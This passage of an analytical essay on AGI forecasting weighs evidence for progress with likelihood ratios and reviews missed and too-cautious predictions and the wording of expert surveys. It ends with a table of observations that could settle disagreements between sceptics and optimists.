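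If the model fails, her estimate should fall to 17 per cent (50 ÷ 290), because it fails in 50 of the 100 worlds and 240 of the 300. Anyone who counts a pass as evidence for a hypothesis has to count a failure as evidence against it. Similarly, sceptics who took the first scores on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that AGI was far away can't dismiss the later scores as meaningless unless they can point to something that changed, such as how much the companies had practised.

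People who agree about the ratios can still disagree about the conclusion. After two independent passes, someone who started at 2 per cent would be at 11 per cent, and someone who started at 80 per cent would be at 96 per cent.

### What "no evidence" commits a sceptic to

A sceptic who claims there is no evidence at all of progress toward AGI must assign a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 to every observation so far. This means believing that a network able to translate, debug code and win olympiad medals was just as likely to appear if current research were not leading to AGI as if it were.

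One way to check the likelihood ratio is to remember how surprised people were by the results. Sceptics who expected them can reasonably use a ratio of 1. Those who would have bet against them in 2019, because neural networks looked like a dead end, gave them a lower probability than the optimists did and should now move at least a little toward the optimists' view.

A sceptic could more easily say that each ratio is close to 1, perhaps 1.1. But ten independent observations of that strength have a combined ratio of about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), slightly more than the single pass in the example. So the sceptic also has to argue that the observations aren't independent, which is reasonable for ten exam scores from one model.

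Some admirers of Popper and Deutsch reject the whole method. They say that probabilities suit poker, which has a fixed pack of cards, but not the growth of knowledge, where new possibilities keep appearing. Nobody can calculate the chance of an idea that nobody has had yet, and the 2.5 in the example is a judgement, not a measurement. But the method often needs only a comparison. For example, Deutsch agreed that if GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and explained how it had done so, that would settle whether it was generally intelligent. He was in effect saying that a general intelligence would be far more likely to do this than anything else would.

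The more practical difficulty is that well-informed people choose different ratios. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what they would expect to happen next if AI systems achieved various results. METR reports significant disagreement about what its kind of measurement implies. Surveys like this are useful because they record how much a result would change people's expectations before anyone knows whether it will happen, which makes it harder for those people to explain the result away later.

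### Movement and nearness

Evidence that AI is moving toward AGI does not show that AGI is near. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum had no doubt that algorithms had made incredible progress, but had no clear idea whether the field stood at 5, 0.5 or 0.05 on a scale where 0 is sometime in the 1950s and 100 is AGI.

Suppose the field took 70 years to reach its present position on that scale. The time left depends on the position, but even more on whether progress is steady or accelerating:

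| Present position | Years left at the same average pace | Years left if the position doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,300 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 14,000 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 140,000 | 11 |

People who disagree a hundredfold about how far the field has come differ by only seven years on the date of AGI in the last column, but by more than 100,000 years in the middle column. Optimists can therefore admit that the field has come almost none of the way and still expect AGI soon. But their argument requires a quantity that keeps doubling and reaches a known value when AGI arrives, and nobody has identified such a quantity.

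METR's time horizon is the best-known candidate. AI Futures Project researchers have used it to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what time horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers. That measure has a clearer threshold, but for replacing programmers rather than for reaching AGI.

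The kind of work that remains also matters. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish grind, which takes hard work and money, from insight. People predict grind fairly well. Studios often release video games late, for example, but their planned dates are rarely absurd. Mathematicians seldom even try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture, because a proof requires insight. AGI could be even harder to predict, since mathematicians at least know exactly what they have to prove.

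If AGI requires only more work and no new insight, a steady trend is good evidence that it is near. If it also requires an insight, models could improve for decades without anyone having it, or someone could have it next week. Armstrong and Sotala found that people who expected AGI once computers reached some level of power often didn't argue that more work would be enough. So how much we can infer from the trends about when AGI will arrive depends on whether the sceptics are right that an insight is missing.

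Evidence that AGI is near must be something much more likely to appear shortly before AGI than long before it. High exam scores are poor evidence because machines might achieve them decades before AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, suggest two better signs. The first is a system that can complete, on its own, software projects lasting several weeks. The second is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They say either should make people revise the assumptions behind a distant date. Deutsch would presumably be unconvinced by the software projects, since people would still have set the goals.

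### The record of missed dates

Optimists have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and so far every date that has passed has been wrong. Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 dated predictions from 1950 onward. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. The predictions often differed by 50 years, but 34 of the 95 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen had failed by 2012, and they showed much the same pattern.

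One explanation for predictions that AI is 20 years away is that this is soon enough to make a researcher's work sound important, but too far off to embarrass them if AI doesn't arrive. The data don't support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

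A spreadsheet error produced the most quoted finding in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the error, and Armstrong and Sotala accept that they made it. They had read a column about how people reached their predictions as if it showed who the experts were. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, among others, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

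Armstrong then grouped the predictions by profession. Among researchers working on AGI, 54 per cent of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers. Predictions of more than 75 years made up 8 per cent of the AGI researchers' total and 23 per cent of the others'. The data are sparse, but they suggest that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts adds that optimistic predictions are also more likely to be published.

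A survey from the 1970s supports this. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked computer scientists when they expected human-level AI, and most correctly thought it would not arrive by 2014. About ten times as many people answered Michie's survey as made the few well-known public predictions before 1980, but Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count it as one prediction. The record of missed dates therefore partly reflects who liked to announce predictions.

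The missed dates are good evidence that people can't predict the year of AGI by intuition, but much weaker evidence about present methods. A researcher in 1965 who promised AGI by 1985 was relying on programs that have little in common with LLMs. That promise would probably have failed whether or not LLMs lead to AGI, so its failure is little evidence either way. A prediction can also be correct except for its date. Turing expected machines to fool judges 30 per cent of the time by 2000, and GPT-4.5 easily passed that mark in 2025.

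### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic. Todd says that a reader who expected their six-month promises to take between six and 18 months would have done pretty well.

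Todd has argued for years that AGI could come by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to score, so his selection may be biased, though he counts himself among those whose forecasts were too slow. A bigger limitation is that all these forecasts cover the same 18 months. If progress was unexpectedly fast in that period, the cautious forecasters were all wrong for the same reason, so the results are closer to one observation than to dozens.

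*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the scenario's forecasters judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as they had expected, and delayed their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Two months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons seemed to be doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. By August, Lifland and colleagues thought progress was 70 to 90 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. The forecasters have revised their dates in both directions, so they are at least responding to evidence, but changes of more than a year within a few months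 show how uncertain the dates are.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website without a named author, grades the most prominent public predictions and had settled five by September 2026. The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would by then be writing 90 per cent of code. Amodei's company, Anthropic, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written over 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May, so his forecast was wrong about the date but not badly wrong about the direction.

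Five predictions are too few to prove anything, but they fit a pattern. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve on tests with clear answers and overestimate how quickly it would take over people's work. Observer describes the same unevenness in 2025, when AI agents made enormous gains in coding and research but sold poorly to consumers. If this pattern lasts, fast progress on benchmarks is stronger evidence that such progress will continue than that a machine able to do any job is coming.

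Some predictions are too vague to be judged too fast or too slow. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction doesn't define AGI. This is unfortunate, because Benaich publicly grades his forecasts every year. He judged two of the previous year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong.

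### The questions behind the surveys

Reports of expert surveys, which many people trust more than any single forecaster, often describe a different question from the one the experts answered.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics and about a fifth students. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Fortune (2025) reported this accurately, but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the result as a judgement on LLMs.

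AAAI asked about making current systems larger, so the answers don't show how many experts deny that LLMs are a step toward AGI. Elsewhere, its report says "we may have some (or most?) of the building blocks" for robots with human-level abilities. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about, so those who answered this question may not be typical even of the 475 respondents. They answered before AI systems won olympiad gold medals.

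The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, is newer and defines AGI precisely as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of its useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. No person meets this very high standard, and a machine that could do every task would still fail if it cost six times as much as human labour.

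The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The overall chance is therefore about 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and doesn't reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s. Reporting that experts expect AGI by 2050 would leave out the "if". The combined figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

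*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the institute's own wording in its report on an earlier survey of the same panel. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that each of several scenarios best matched reality, but the report presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. The two can be very different. If every expert gives one scenario a 40 per cent chance and two others 30 per cent each, they may all expect the whole panel to choose the first, though none of them thinks it more likely than not. The institute has since corrected the wording.

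Expert forecasts of AGI can depend more on how the question is worded than on what the experts know. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues, who review these surveys, warn that experts have no track record on AGI to check their forecasts against. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests, based on recent benchmark results, that its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

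Expert forecasts have at least been moving in one direction, toward earlier dates. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five kinds of forecaster it reviewed had shortened their estimates. But it is easy to count this evidence twice, because the experts changed their minds largely in response to systems such as ChatGPT. Readers who have already taken those systems into account should change their own estimates very little because of the experts' shift.

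The AAAI and Forecasting Research Institute results are compatible, because experts may well expect AGI this century and also think it will require methods that haven't been invented yet.

### Observations that would change minds

Observations are most useful when the two sides now give them very different probabilities. Each observation in the table could turn out either way, and if one result supports a side, the opposite result must count against it. A deadline like the one in Marcus's bet would make the observations stronger evidence.

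The table omits two disagreements because no observation could settle them. One is which definition of AGI to use, and the other is whether it is a category mistake to say that any program thinks.

| Disagreement | Sceptics predict | Optimists predict | Observation that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether wider abilities lead to general intelligence | Models will get better at set tasks but never find their own problems (Deutsch) | Models will start to choose worthwhile problems as their range grows | Whether a model picks an important open problem and solves it, and a look inside the model confirms its account of how |
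| Whether machines can handle what is truly new | Models will fail whenever examiners use unfamiliar material (Landgrebe and Smith) | Models will master each new kind of test sooner than the last | First scores on a new kind of test, before companies can practise on anything similar |
| Whether notes can replace lasting learning | An LLM with notes will soon stop improving at a job (Sutton) | Notes and occasional retraining will be enough | How a model and a new employee each improve at the same job over six months |
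| Whether language is a good basis for understanding the physical world | Robots built on LLMs won't manage unfamiliar housework (LeCun) | They will, with enough training | Which kind of system first does chores reliably in homes it has never seen |
| Whether brains learn from so little because of innate rewards | Networks will need far less data once they have similar signals (Marblestone, Byrnes) | Ordinary training will close most of the gap | How much data two otherwise identical networks need, one with the signals and one without |
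| Whether models can judge research ideas | They will do the engineering but pursue dull or mistaken ideas | Their judgement will improve as they take on longer projects | How experts rate unlabelled projects by models and by people new to the question |
| Whether brain maps can lead to a working copy | Simulations will reproduce reflexes but not learning | Better measurements will supply what the maps leave out | Whether a simulated worm or fly learns what the real animal learns |
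| How near AGI is | Designers will keep finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines | Designers will soon run out of them | What designers find in a year of trying, and whether models can finish projects of several weeks alone |
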